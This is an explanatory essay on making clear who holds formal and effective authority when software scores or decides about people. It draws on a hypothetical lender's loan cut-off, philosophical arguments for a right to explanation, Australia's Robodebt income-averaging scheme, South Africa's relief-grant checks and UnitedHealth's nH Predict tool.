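# Transparency about who holds authority in AI-assisted decisions

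## What authority and transparency mean when software takes part in a decision

An AI-assisted decision is any decision about a person in which software scores, sorts, recommends or decides. Lenders, insurers, welfare offices, employers and visa sections make such decisions. The software may be a machine-learning model, which derives its own rules from past data, or a few fixed rules. The decision subject is the person whose loan, benefit or visa is at stake. Much of the discussion about these decisions is about whether anyone can explain what the software does. People who are refused often also want to know who decided and who could still change the decision, and that can be hard to find out even when the software is simple.

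A hypothetical lender scores 1,000 applicants for a personal loan. Its credit risk committee has to choose a cut-off, the score below which the lender refuses an applicant. A cut-off of 600 would mean 120 refusals, and 620 would mean 180. The committee picks 620. A loan officer then reviews the refusals, overturns 4 of them and signs the letters.

The officer's name is on every letter. But the committee's choice between 600 and 620 changed the outcome for 60 people and the officer changed it for 4, so most of the power to settle outcomes lay with the committee. (Strictly, if all 4 reversals went to people who scored between 600 and 619, the choice of cut-off made a final difference to 56 people. The comparison hardly moves.)

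### Formal and effective authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave economists terms for two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, which may come from law, a contract or a job description. Real authority, or effective authority, is the actual power to determine the outcome, regardless of who signs the decision.

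Their model has a principal, who holds the right to choose among projects, and an agent, who investigates the projects and recommends one. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$, and each has to spend effort to raise those odds. A principal who has learned the values picks her own favourite. A principal who hasn't will accept the agent's proposal, because picking blind could turn out worse. If her favourite project is worth $B$ to her, and the agent's favourite is worth on average a fraction $\alpha$ of that, her expected payoff is

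$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $g_P(E)$ is the cost of her effort. The middle term is the rubber stamp. Put in $E = 0.1$ and $e = 0.9$, purely for illustration: the principal makes her own choice 10% of the time, the agent's proposal goes through 81% of the time, and in the remaining 9% neither of them knows enough to go ahead with anything. She has the right to reverse every one of those proposals.

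In this model, rubber-stamping is sensible for a badly informed person so long as the proposals are usually decent. Aghion and Tirole count overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates effective authority. The loan officer is in much the same position, since spending half an hour on each of 180 refusals would take 90 hours, more than two working weeks.

The analogy is limited because a score, unlike Aghion and Tirole's agent, has no interests of its own. Their agent is a person who favours projects that bring perks or a better career. With a score, the relevant interests are those of the people who built it and chose the cut-off, some of whom rank above the officer. The officer therefore has formal authority over individual files but depends on information that superiors have shaped.

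A low count of overrides, meaning authorised departures from the software's output, also proves little by itself. An officer who reverses 4 of 180 recommendations may have read every file carefully, been free to reverse any of them and agreed with the other 176. That officer has plenty of effective authority. Another officer with the same count may have very little authority, because he or she sees a score and a "decline" flag and has three minutes a file. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what each officer saw, how long each had, and how this lender treats staff who override often. Human review, the examination of a case by a person who can change the outcome, is nominal when that person lacks the time, information or power to do so.

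### Where people exercise authority

The cut-off is only one of the places where someone at the lender settles part of the result.

| Point | What someone settles there | Who, at the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether a good customer is one who repays on time or one who earns the lender most | Senior management |
| Data | Which past loans, and which facts about applicants, count as evidence | The lender's analysts |
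| Model | How those facts combine into a score | An outside vendor |
| Cut-off | The score below which the lender refuses | The credit risk committee |
| Individual decision | Whether to follow the score in this case | The loan officer |
| Appeal | Whether to reopen a refusal, and on what grounds | A complaints team |

An applicant will normally meet only the officer and the complaints team. The choice of purpose is the easiest to overlook. A customer who always pays late, and always pays the late fee, is a bad risk or a good customer depending on the definition, which the officer doesn't choose. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) note in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the designer entirely controls a system's objectives, training data and model type.

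When the designer is an outside firm, authority may move outside the institution. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, count technical specialists and vendors, as well as the staff who use the system, among those who hold power over people subject to a decision. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for pretrial detention in the United States. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over a decision that had belonged to the state. Judges kept the formal authority to detain or release, but the company's choices about how to measure risk became part of the judgment. The company had never gone through the process that gives a court its right to decide.

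### What a decision subject may need to know

Suppose one of the lender's applicants scored 611. There are four things she may need to find out:

- that the lender used software at all;
- how the software affected the result;
- who could have decided otherwise;
- how to challenge the result.

She can have any of these without the rest. From a line in the small print about "automated tools", she learns only that software played a part. From a letter that gives her score, the cut-off and the two facts that lowered her score the most, she can understand the software's effect fairly well, but she still doesn't know that a committee chose the cut-off, or that she would have had the loan if it had been 600. For most of the 60 people between the two cut-offs, the officer could not have decided otherwise, even though being given the officer's name and phone number suggests it. A right of appeal can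 also be real but not cover the applicant's problem. If the complaints team may correct a wrongly recorded debt but may not question the cut-off, an applicant on 611 with an accurate file can complain, but the team has nothing it can fix.

Which item matters most depends on what the applicant wants to do. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", a set of abilities for looking after their own interests inside an institution. These include telling rule-makers what their interests are, adjusting their conduct to the current rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. An applicant who wants to qualify next year needs to know which facts count. One who suspects an error needs to know what the file contained and where to send the correction. One who thinks 620 is too strict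 needs to know that there is a committee.

Vredenburgh limits the claim to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that provide goods people can't easily do without. One of her examples is the school system of Washington, D.C., which used a model called IMPACT, developed by Mathematica Policy Research, to identify weak teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs knew it had been used but couldn't find anyone to tell them why they were fired.

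She means a moral right, separate from the legal right to an explanation in European data protection law. But the same four items are useful for checking any transparency duty, meaning any legal or organisational obligation to tell someone about a system, a decision or the people responsible for it. A duty can cover one item fully and none of the others.

### Secrecy, complexity and scattered responsibility

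Opacity is a person's inability to find out how a decision came about or who had the final say. It has several sources that call for different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases in which the affected person can't learn the reasons for a decision, although the institution could if it wanted to. A bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided" is an example. Institutions usually defend such secrecy by arguing that people would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg report that New York City officials have used both arguments to justify not telling parents how the school admissions lottery works.

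Cofone and Strandburg think these defences cover much less than their users suppose. Disclosure seriously raises the risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold. The score must be an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to measure. The disclosure must concern something that people can change. Changing it must take little enough effort or money to be worthwhile. And the change must improve the score without making the person any more deserving of a good result. An applicant who pays down a credit card because she has learned that card debt counts may have become a better borrower, which isn't gaming.

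By that test, information about authority is the safest of the lender's secrets to publish. Applicants can't change who sits on the credit risk committee or when it last moved the cut-off, so they can't use that knowledge to cheat. The trade-secret defence is a little stronger, since a rival who knew the cut-off was 620 might target the people just below it. That is a reason to be careful with the number, but not much of a reason to hide which body chose it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the trade-secret defence is weaker still where a public body has paid for a custom-built system, because the contract has already covered the cost of inventing it.

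They also want disclosure to differ by audience, since an auditor can see details that would be risky to give to applicants or competitors. They would start by disclosing error rates and how the errors are distributed across groups, because these figures reveal little. If the errors fall unevenly, they would treat that as grounds for demanding more disclosure. They suspect that warnings about people gaming the system usually come from the party that gains most from secrecy.

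Technical complexity is different because the institution may not know the answer either. Müller calls opacity "standard" when a machine-learning system's workings are obscure to its own analysts, and "deep" when even the best efforts of experts could not remove the obscurity. Both make a score hard to explain, but they are easily invoked for choices they don't affect. A lender whose vendor uses a neural network that nobody can read may be unable to explain why an applicant scored 611, but it could still explain in a sentence or two why it set the cutoff at 620 instead of 600.

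When responsibility is scattered, it can be impossible to find out who made a decision, even if nobody is keeping a secret and the software is simple. The officer says, truthfully, that the score was too low. The vendor says that lenders choose their own cut-offs. The committee says that officers have discretion in individual cases. Vredenburgh traces this to the division of labour, since large organisations spread knowledge of their rules and of the relevant facts across many people as a by-product of coordinating their work. Publishing the model's code would not fix this; someone has to write down who decided what. Until that happens, the officer may keep answering for refusals that the committee in effect decided, which is an accountability-authority asymmetry.

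### Lazar's argument from publicity

Vredenburgh's case for explanation starts from the interests of the person subject to the decision, while the philosopher Seth Lazar's starts from the political community. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, summarises Lazar's conclusion that when systems shape what people may know and have, those who design and deploy them owe the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to judge whether this power over them is legitimate.

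Lazar argues that power over other people needs justifying even when it produces good results, because it threatens their freedom, their standing as equals and their collective control of their own affairs. The powerful must therefore be properly authorised and follow proper procedures (clear rules, appropriate evidence, like treatment of like cases). The argument depends on a further publicity requirement, that procedures and authorisation confer legitimacy only if the community can determine that they are in place. The community cannot do so without knowing how decisions are made and who makes them, so the powerful have a duty to explain.

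Lazar argues that secrecy can spoil an otherwise proper decision, partly because it undermines equality. Social relations consist partly in how people understand them, so a person who can't tell whether an official treats her as an equal doesn't stand in an equal relation to that official, however scrupulous the official is. Secrecy also undermines authorisation, which Lazar compares to consent. Consent counts for little when people don't know what they are consenting to, and they need to be able to withdraw it. Lazar imagines a town that decides to deputise 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them directly and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish that the passer-by didn't drop. The stranger may be a genuine constable, but nobody can check, and Lazar concludes that the town tried to grant authority and failed.

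The resulting duty is modest in some respects. The powerful owe it mainly to the community, so they need not explain every decision to every person. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to get an adequate account, but an account of the whole system will often be enough. Where openness would encourage people to game the system, the explanation can go to the community's representatives instead. Abiri suggests similar substitutes where explaining each decision isn't feasible: published principles about what a system will and won't do, short reason letters for serious decisions, and a predictable way to get a second look. But Lazar asks for more about authority than most explanations of software contain. There must be an audit trail that leads from a decision to the person who made it, and from that person to whoever gave them the right to make it. The lender's explanation would therefore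 need to include the committee's minutes and the resolution that empowered the committee, as well as the facts that lowered the score.

Patients take drugs that work for reasons nobody understands, but Lazar argues that this doesn't show accuracy matters more than explanation elsewhere, because medicine has features that most uses of power lack: trials can check the results, patients have grounds to trust doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. The lender, by contrast, never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid, and its interests differ from theirs.

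The most disputable part of Lazar's argument is the claim that secrecy itself destroys legitimacy. A critic could say that a scrupulous office working in secret is legitimate and merely unverifiable. Much depends on how legitimacy is defined. For Abiri, it depends on whether the people subject to power believe that it is rightful, so opacity does direct damage by stopping them from forming that belief. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that it depends on whether the power really meets the moral conditions, whatever people believe, and they point out that Enron and Volkswagen had excellent reputations until their misconduct came out. On either account, people can't correct an abuse of power, or take the power back, if they have no means of discovering the abuse. This weaker version of Lazar's claim is probably enough to support most transparency duties.

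It is also less clear how far the argument applies to private business. Lazar distinguishes public bodies that act in the community's name, private bodies that do public work on its behalf (such as platforms enforcing copyright law), and ordinary companies that merely operate with its permission. The lender is an ordinary company, and Lazar holds only that some demands of proper authority apply to such companies. Stone and Mittelstadt add that a firm setting loan conditions may already hold its power legitimately under existing law, and that scrutiny should focus on whatever is new in the relationship. So the argument applies more strongly to a visa office than to a lender, and at the lender it applies more strongly to the vendor's unannounced role than to the old practice of turning people down.

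### The double-standard objection

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer working without a score might refuse someone on a hunch and then sincerely cite the applicant's debts. In experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, were handed the other photograph by sleight of hand, and mostly gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, given how unreliable people's explanations of themselves generally are. They suggest this may be because critics overestimate how transparent people are. Psychologists have found signs of that overestimate. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues,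 who think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decision-making.

Zerilli and colleagues want explanations at the level at which people justify their actions to each other. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining behaviour by treating whatever produces it as having beliefs and goals. A loan applicant should hear something like the reasons a human lender would give. A description of the model's internal architecture would be less useful than those reasons, and it would be more than anyone asks of a human lender.

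Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Hill disputes the second premise because two decision-makers can be equally opaque while what is hidden in one is much riskier. Hidden human processes are fairly uniform from person to person and have been stable for a very long time, whereas AI systems differ in their data, goals and design and change quickly. For example, a prejudiced official discriminates in familiar ways, but a model may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

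How much this helps depends on the system. A scorecard of a dozen fixed items that the lender hasn't changed in ten years is more consistent than any loan officer, so Hill's reply gives little reason to demand more of it than of an officer. The scorecard's reach is a better reason, because a change of cut-off applies to all 1,000 applicants at once, while an officer's hunch affects only that officer's own applicants.

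Vredenburgh's position suggests accepting the comparison and raising the standard for people. She opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court arrests and kills a man who never learns the charge, with no algorithm involved. Her right to explanation applies to any unavoidable hierarchy, whether or not humans staff it. If human bureaucracies fall short of it, they should be criticized for that.

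Lazar has the most useful answer for questions of authority, though. Institutions explain a decision by saying which procedure people followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave and who had the right to decide. This has never required knowing what people were thinking. The members of the credit risk committee may not fully know their own motives for choosing 620, but they can still produce the date of the meeting, the forecasts of 120 and 180 refusals, and the reason they recorded.

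The objection still holds against demands to see inside the model when a plain statement of reasons would serve the applicant better. But a statement such as "Your debts were too high for our system", which is the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, leaves out the committee, even if it describes the score fairly. An applicant who read it would have no reason to suspect that 60 of the refusals came from a choice between two numbers.

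## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the debts nobody had lawfully decided

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used no machine learning. Software applied a few fixed rules to tax records, and the arithmetic was simple enough to do by hand. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the public inquiry into the scheme, which called the system "extremely rigid" because its coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them.

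The case shows how people can lose track of authority even when the technology is easy to understand. People had written every rule, and no vendor's secret model was involved, but the government still took more than four years to admit that it had no legal basis for the most important rule.

### How averaging created false debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings for each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits office, which pays them less for fortnights in which they earn more. Employers separately report each worker's annual earnings to the tax office. Robodebt's software divided the annual figure by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the recipient had reported for each fortnight.

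Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings at all. She correctly reports zero for each fortnight on benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so her averaged income in dollars per fortnight is

$$\frac{13 \times 2{,}000 + 13 \times 0}{26} = 1{,}000$$

On paper she now has A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she spent on benefit. If Centrelink deducts 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (another invented rule), the calculated overpayment is A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 over the 13 fortnights, even though she owes nothing.

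Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many benefit recipients do casual work or move in and out of jobs. The agency had good reason to know this. In 2014, before the launch, its own analysis showed that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff had worked out manually. That finding comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The Attorney-General's Department summarised the inquiry's report chapter by chapter, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released the summary. (The 95% figure gives no idea how far apart the two amounts were, but it should have been enough to stop the project for a closer look.)

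Kyrou (2024), a judge who was then president of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, describes the agency's earlier practice in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. A compliance officer picked out the mismatches most likely to mean an overpayment, and often asked the recipient and the employer for evidence. Under Robodebt the agency asked only the recipient to explain, usually online. If she didn't answer, or the agency found her answer unsatisfactory, it treated the averaged figure as correct and raised the debt. It also added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the invented debt to A$5,720.

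The rule for people who didn't respond mattered a great deal, because about 60% of the 2,600 people in a 2015 pilot didn't, far more than officials had assumed in the budget. When people didn't respond, the outcome depended on a default that someone had chosen in advance, like the hypothetical lender's cut-off. In 2017, after heavy criticism, the minister required a manual step before any averaging. A person now handled the file, but the rule was the same, and over the next three financial years the agency used averaging in between 52% and 66% of debt calculations.

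### How the legal question became someone else's

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy, while the Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and therefore Robodebt.

The idea came from compliance staff at Human Services, who were under pressure to find savings. They misread a section of the legislation that allows averaging only in particular circumstances, and wrote in a June 2014 paper that legislation was no barrier. Later that year, lawyers at Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not comply with the law. Social Services passed the objection on to Human Services in January 2015, and Human Services responded by removing the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from its draft brief.

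Even so, the brief that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed in February 2015 said the plan needed new legislation. A month later the plan went to Cabinet's budget committee as part of one of 51 proposals from his portfolio. By then officials had removed any explicit mention of averaging and added a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved the plan.

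Cabinet formally made the decision, but its members approved a description that didn't mention averaging, and officials then ran a scheme that depended on it. The committee was in the position of Aghion and Tirole's badly informed principal, with the added problem that officials meant to carry out a different proposal from the one it was shown.

Two investigations reached different conclusions about who was to blame for this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while the Cabinet paper was being prepared. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or by Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services. The Royal Commission had been harsher on both, finding that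 Campbell knew the paper was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal position had apparently changed. Morrison had told the inquiry that he wasn't privy to the departments' discussions about legality, according to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022). The two sets of conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because the anti-corruption body was applying a statutory definition of corruption.

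Once the scheme was running, almost everyone involved could assume that legality was somebody else's job. The human services minister in 2016 and 2017 believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to keep averaging. The social services minister trusted that the budget process had dealt with the legal questions, although he didn't know whether the Cabinet paper had mentioned averaging. The tax office supplied the data, and the government later argued that the tax office didn't have to be certain what Human Services did with them, a claim the Royal Commission doubted. Private debt collectors worked on commission and had little reason to ask whether a debt was valid. In-house lawyers gave advice when officers asked for it, then left those officers to decide what to do with it.

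The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a good chance to break this pattern in early 2017, when the office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission judged to be corrupt conduct. The head of the department, who was unaware of the 2014 advice and didn't ask whether any advice existed, signed a letter stating that the scheme complied with the law. That April, the Ombudsman's independent report gave substantial weight to this assurance from Social Services. Both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme, and a new human services minister also relied on it.

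At least five legal warnings reached one department or the other before the scheme stopped.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What officials did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services | Passed on the objection but not the advice itself; left averaging out of the Cabinet paper |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, ruling on one person's debt | Chose not to appeal, and carried on averaging |
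| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, an outside law firm | Paid the invoice and left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | The Australian Government Solicitor, which gives the government legal advice | Took five months to prepare and deliver a brief to the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government law officer | Told the minister after 35 days and Social Services after 44 |

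Some of these delays came from dishonesty and others only from habit. The Clayton Utz advice stayed in draft without anyone having to suppress it, because an officer who had commissioned it didn't take it further and moved to another job, and no one else had a duty to finish it.

### What frontline staff said and were told

Compliance officers could see the fault in the files they handled. In early 2016, one of them, Colleen Taylor, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process failed to gather the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly, and then took the concern to her directors. In January 2017 Campbell emailed staff to complain of misrepresentations in the media and to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor emailed her directly the same day. The Royal Commission found that the assurance was false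 and that Campbell failed to engage with what Taylor had written. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor was among the public servants who told the inquiry that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

In another Canberra Times report, Taren Preston, a social worker at the department, described a culture of "so sad, too bad". Johnson (2023) describes submissions from frontline staff who said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. The staff withheld their names because they feared repercussions. Anonymous accounts are hard to test, and the Royal Commission cautioned that the staff it heard from might not be typical. Neilson (2026) reports in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* that one staff member alleges the agency, since renamed Services Australia, mistreated her for taking part in the inquiry.

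These workers faced an accountability-authority asymmetry. They took calls from people who had received demands, but could not change the rule behind those demands. One told the inquiry of listening to suicide attempts over the phone. The inquiry also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. When the online system could not cope, the department gave recipients a way to speak to a person. From 2018 it filled some of those jobs through labour-hire companies, whose workers were even further from the people who could stop the averaging.

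### Rulings that outsiders never saw

A recipient who disputed a debt had to disprove it. The agency pursued overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so this could mean finding six-year-old payslips from an employer that no longer existed. People who failed to persuade the department could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace government decisions with its own.

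In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal for decades, heard one of these cases. He asked the Department of Human Services for submissions on specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law, which left the burden of proof with the department. He directed it to recalculate from actual fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain.

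The department followed the ruling only for that one recipient and went on averaging for everyone else, although its lawyers found no error in the ruling and therefore no ground for appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted its use in about 114. This ratio of nearly four to one can't be used as an error rate for the whole scheme, because people who appeal are a selected group (the same problem affects appeal reversals in American health insurance). But officials could still see from these decisions that tribunal members kept rejecting the same method.

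Hardly anyone outside the department could see its losses at the tribunal, because first-tier hearings were private, with only the recipient present, and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. It usually did publish second-tier decisions, but recipients who had won had no reason to appeal. Only the department could take those cases to the second tier, and it never pursued one to a ruling. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out that the cases would have become public if either department had done so.

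The department's decision not to appeal was unusual. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that Carney told the inquiry the department normally "rapidly appealed" rulings that threatened a major policy. Officials put the reason in writing in May 2018, when they recommended against challenging another loss because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

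The department also didn't tell tribunal members about earlier rulings when they heard new cases, so a member deciding a debt in late 2017 might never have heard of Carney's reasoning. It then justified ignoring the adverse decisions by saying that members were not unanimous, though its failure to share the rulings had helped keep them divided. No one told the department's secretary about the adverse decisions either, even though the law required the secretary to take relevant rulings into account.

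Unlike the hypothetical lender's complaints team, which could correct a file but not question the cut-off, Carney questioned the rule itself. He found it unlawful, but his decision bound the department only in the case before him. The prospect of a public judgment made the government change course. In February 2019 a recipient, Ms Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and within days the department recalculated it. The Royal Commission concluded that the government's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. Deanna Amato filed a second case in June. Defending these cases forced the department to obtain the outside legal opinions it had avoided for years, and in October its own counsel advised that it had no properly arguable defence against Amato. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone.

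### The people and the money

Under the scheme, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to The New Daily (2024). Officials had budgeted for savings of about A$4.8 billion, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and unwind, a net loss of A$565 million.

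A class action began on the day of the November 2019 announcement. The government settled it a year later for A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation, by The New Daily's figures. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021 as fair on the evidence available, according to a timeline by Gordon Legal, the law firm running the class action, reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the government had not handed over in the class action. The firm says these documents show that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The discovery led the firm to appeal against the settlement in September 2024 to add claims of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that involves deliberate abuse of official power.

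A court approved the resulting settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government after the class actions at more than A$2.4 billion. The latest compensation covers about 125,000 people, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September Parliament passed a law to protect the payments from tax and benefit income tests. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) tracks the bill's progress. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that funded the litigation has appealed over its payout.

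### Reform since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automation in its services. Wherever a department automates decisions, it should:

- give affected people a clear path to review;
- explain on its website, in plain language, that it uses automation and how the process works;
- make its business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.

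The Commission also proposed a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and better channels for frontline staff to report problems.

Under these measures, a person affected by a decision would learn that software played a part, how it worked and how to challenge the result, but not who chose the rule or who could drop it. Other recommendations come closer to disclosing that, such as attaching relevant legal advice to budget proposals and setting standards for documenting important decisions, but those records could remain inside government.

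Robodebt gives some reason to doubt that publishing the rules would have been enough. Critics were attacking averaging in the press by the end of 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. Carney told the inquiry that the budget papers alone had set off "all sorts of alarm bells". Outsiders lacked the 2014 legal advice and the tribunal rulings, which would have shown that officials had been warned and were losing cases. Earlier publication might still have helped, before the government had counted the savings and defended the scheme in public.

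The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, but the Commission listed 57. The government's figure matches the count of numbered recommendations, so its acceptance appears to leave out the one unnumbered recommendation. That recommendation was to repeal the section of the Freedom of Information Act that protects Cabinet documents, and to stop treating the label "Cabinet document" as sufficient reason for secrecy.

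The government promised only to consider a legal framework for automation and an audit body, as iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In March 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law mandating transparency and oversight, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). She also demanded the release of the Royal Commission's sealed chapter, which referred individuals for investigation. The government withheld that chapter for more than two years before publishing it, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

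Reform of the appeals system has gone further. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. Its president must publish decisions they consider legally significant and inform ministers of systemic problems that emerge in its cases. The tribunal can compel a department to attend a hearing. The president can send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must normally take into account in similar cases. The law also revived the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body the government had defunded in 2015, the year Robodebt began.

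Kyrou is confident that these powers would have exposed Robodebt in 2017. He concedes that a department could still avoid a panel ruling by settling with the individual, though the president could then alert ministers and ask the council to investigate. The weak point is probably earlier in the process, since publication and referral both depend on a president recognising that a ruling on one person's debt matters for everyone else's. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, is less optimistic overall. He thinks the reforms protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harm, but do little about the structural causes, which presumably include the pressure to find welfare savings that led to the scheme.

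### South Africa's relief grant

Unlike Robodebt, South Africa's automated check on grant applicants had an explicit legal basis. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, and it now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that regulations of April 2022 restricted applications to the internet and in many cases made the automated result final. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income, and any deposit could count, including a loan or money held for someone else. Appeals also had to be made online.

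The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that the target group was 18.3 million people. The online-only rule and the vetting both tightened access, so the bank checks can't account for the whole fall. As in Australia, a crude proxy for income saved the government money, and the people it misclassified had to get the errors corrected.

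South Africa's government, however, had written the checks into law, so the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants could challenge the regulations themselves. Australian recipients could challenge only their individual debts, which the department could recalculate when a case threatened the scheme. In January 2025 South Africa's High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026.

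## Predicted lengths of stay in American health insurance

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. About half of those eligible get it through Medicare Advantage, a scheme in which private insurers provide the benefits under contract. The government pays an insurer a set monthly amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more when members use less care. Congress hoped private plans would hold down costs, which they do partly by checking whether care is necessary before paying for it.

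After leaving hospital, a patient with a broken hip may spend several weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The insurer decides whether to pay for the admission and, later, when to stop paying. Medicare's legal test is whether the patient still needs skilled care every day and can, in practice, get it only as an inpatient in such a facility. How long similar patients stayed is not part of that test, although it may be a decent guide to when to apply it. Patients suing UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, allege that it replaced the test with an estimate based on similar patients' stays, produced by a tool called nH Predict.

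### What nH Predict supplies and who can refuse

naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, manages care after hospital on behalf of insurers. It started working for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in 2020 for $2.5 billion. (Since 2024 its name has been Home & Community Care, according to Becker’s, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.)

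The tool estimates how long a patient will stay from the outcomes of similar earlier patients. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients who sued say the database covers six million people and the tool matches patients by diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The tool also estimates how much function the patient may regain and how much therapy they may need, and it shows where similar patients went afterwards.

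UnitedHealth Group's fullest account of who decides is in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals. They can approve care, but only the company's medical directors, about 122 physicians, can refuse it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is necessary passes the case to one of them. Formal authority to refuse therefore lies with a doctor who works for the insurer's subsidiary and has probably never met the patient. The patient's own doctor can recommend more care but can't make the insurer pay for it.

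According to UnitedHealth Group, the medical directors don't rely on nH Predict. The coordinators do use it, both to plan the patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next review, when they check whether the patient still qualifies. (The company adds that the coordinator's own clinical judgment has the last word on the schedule.)

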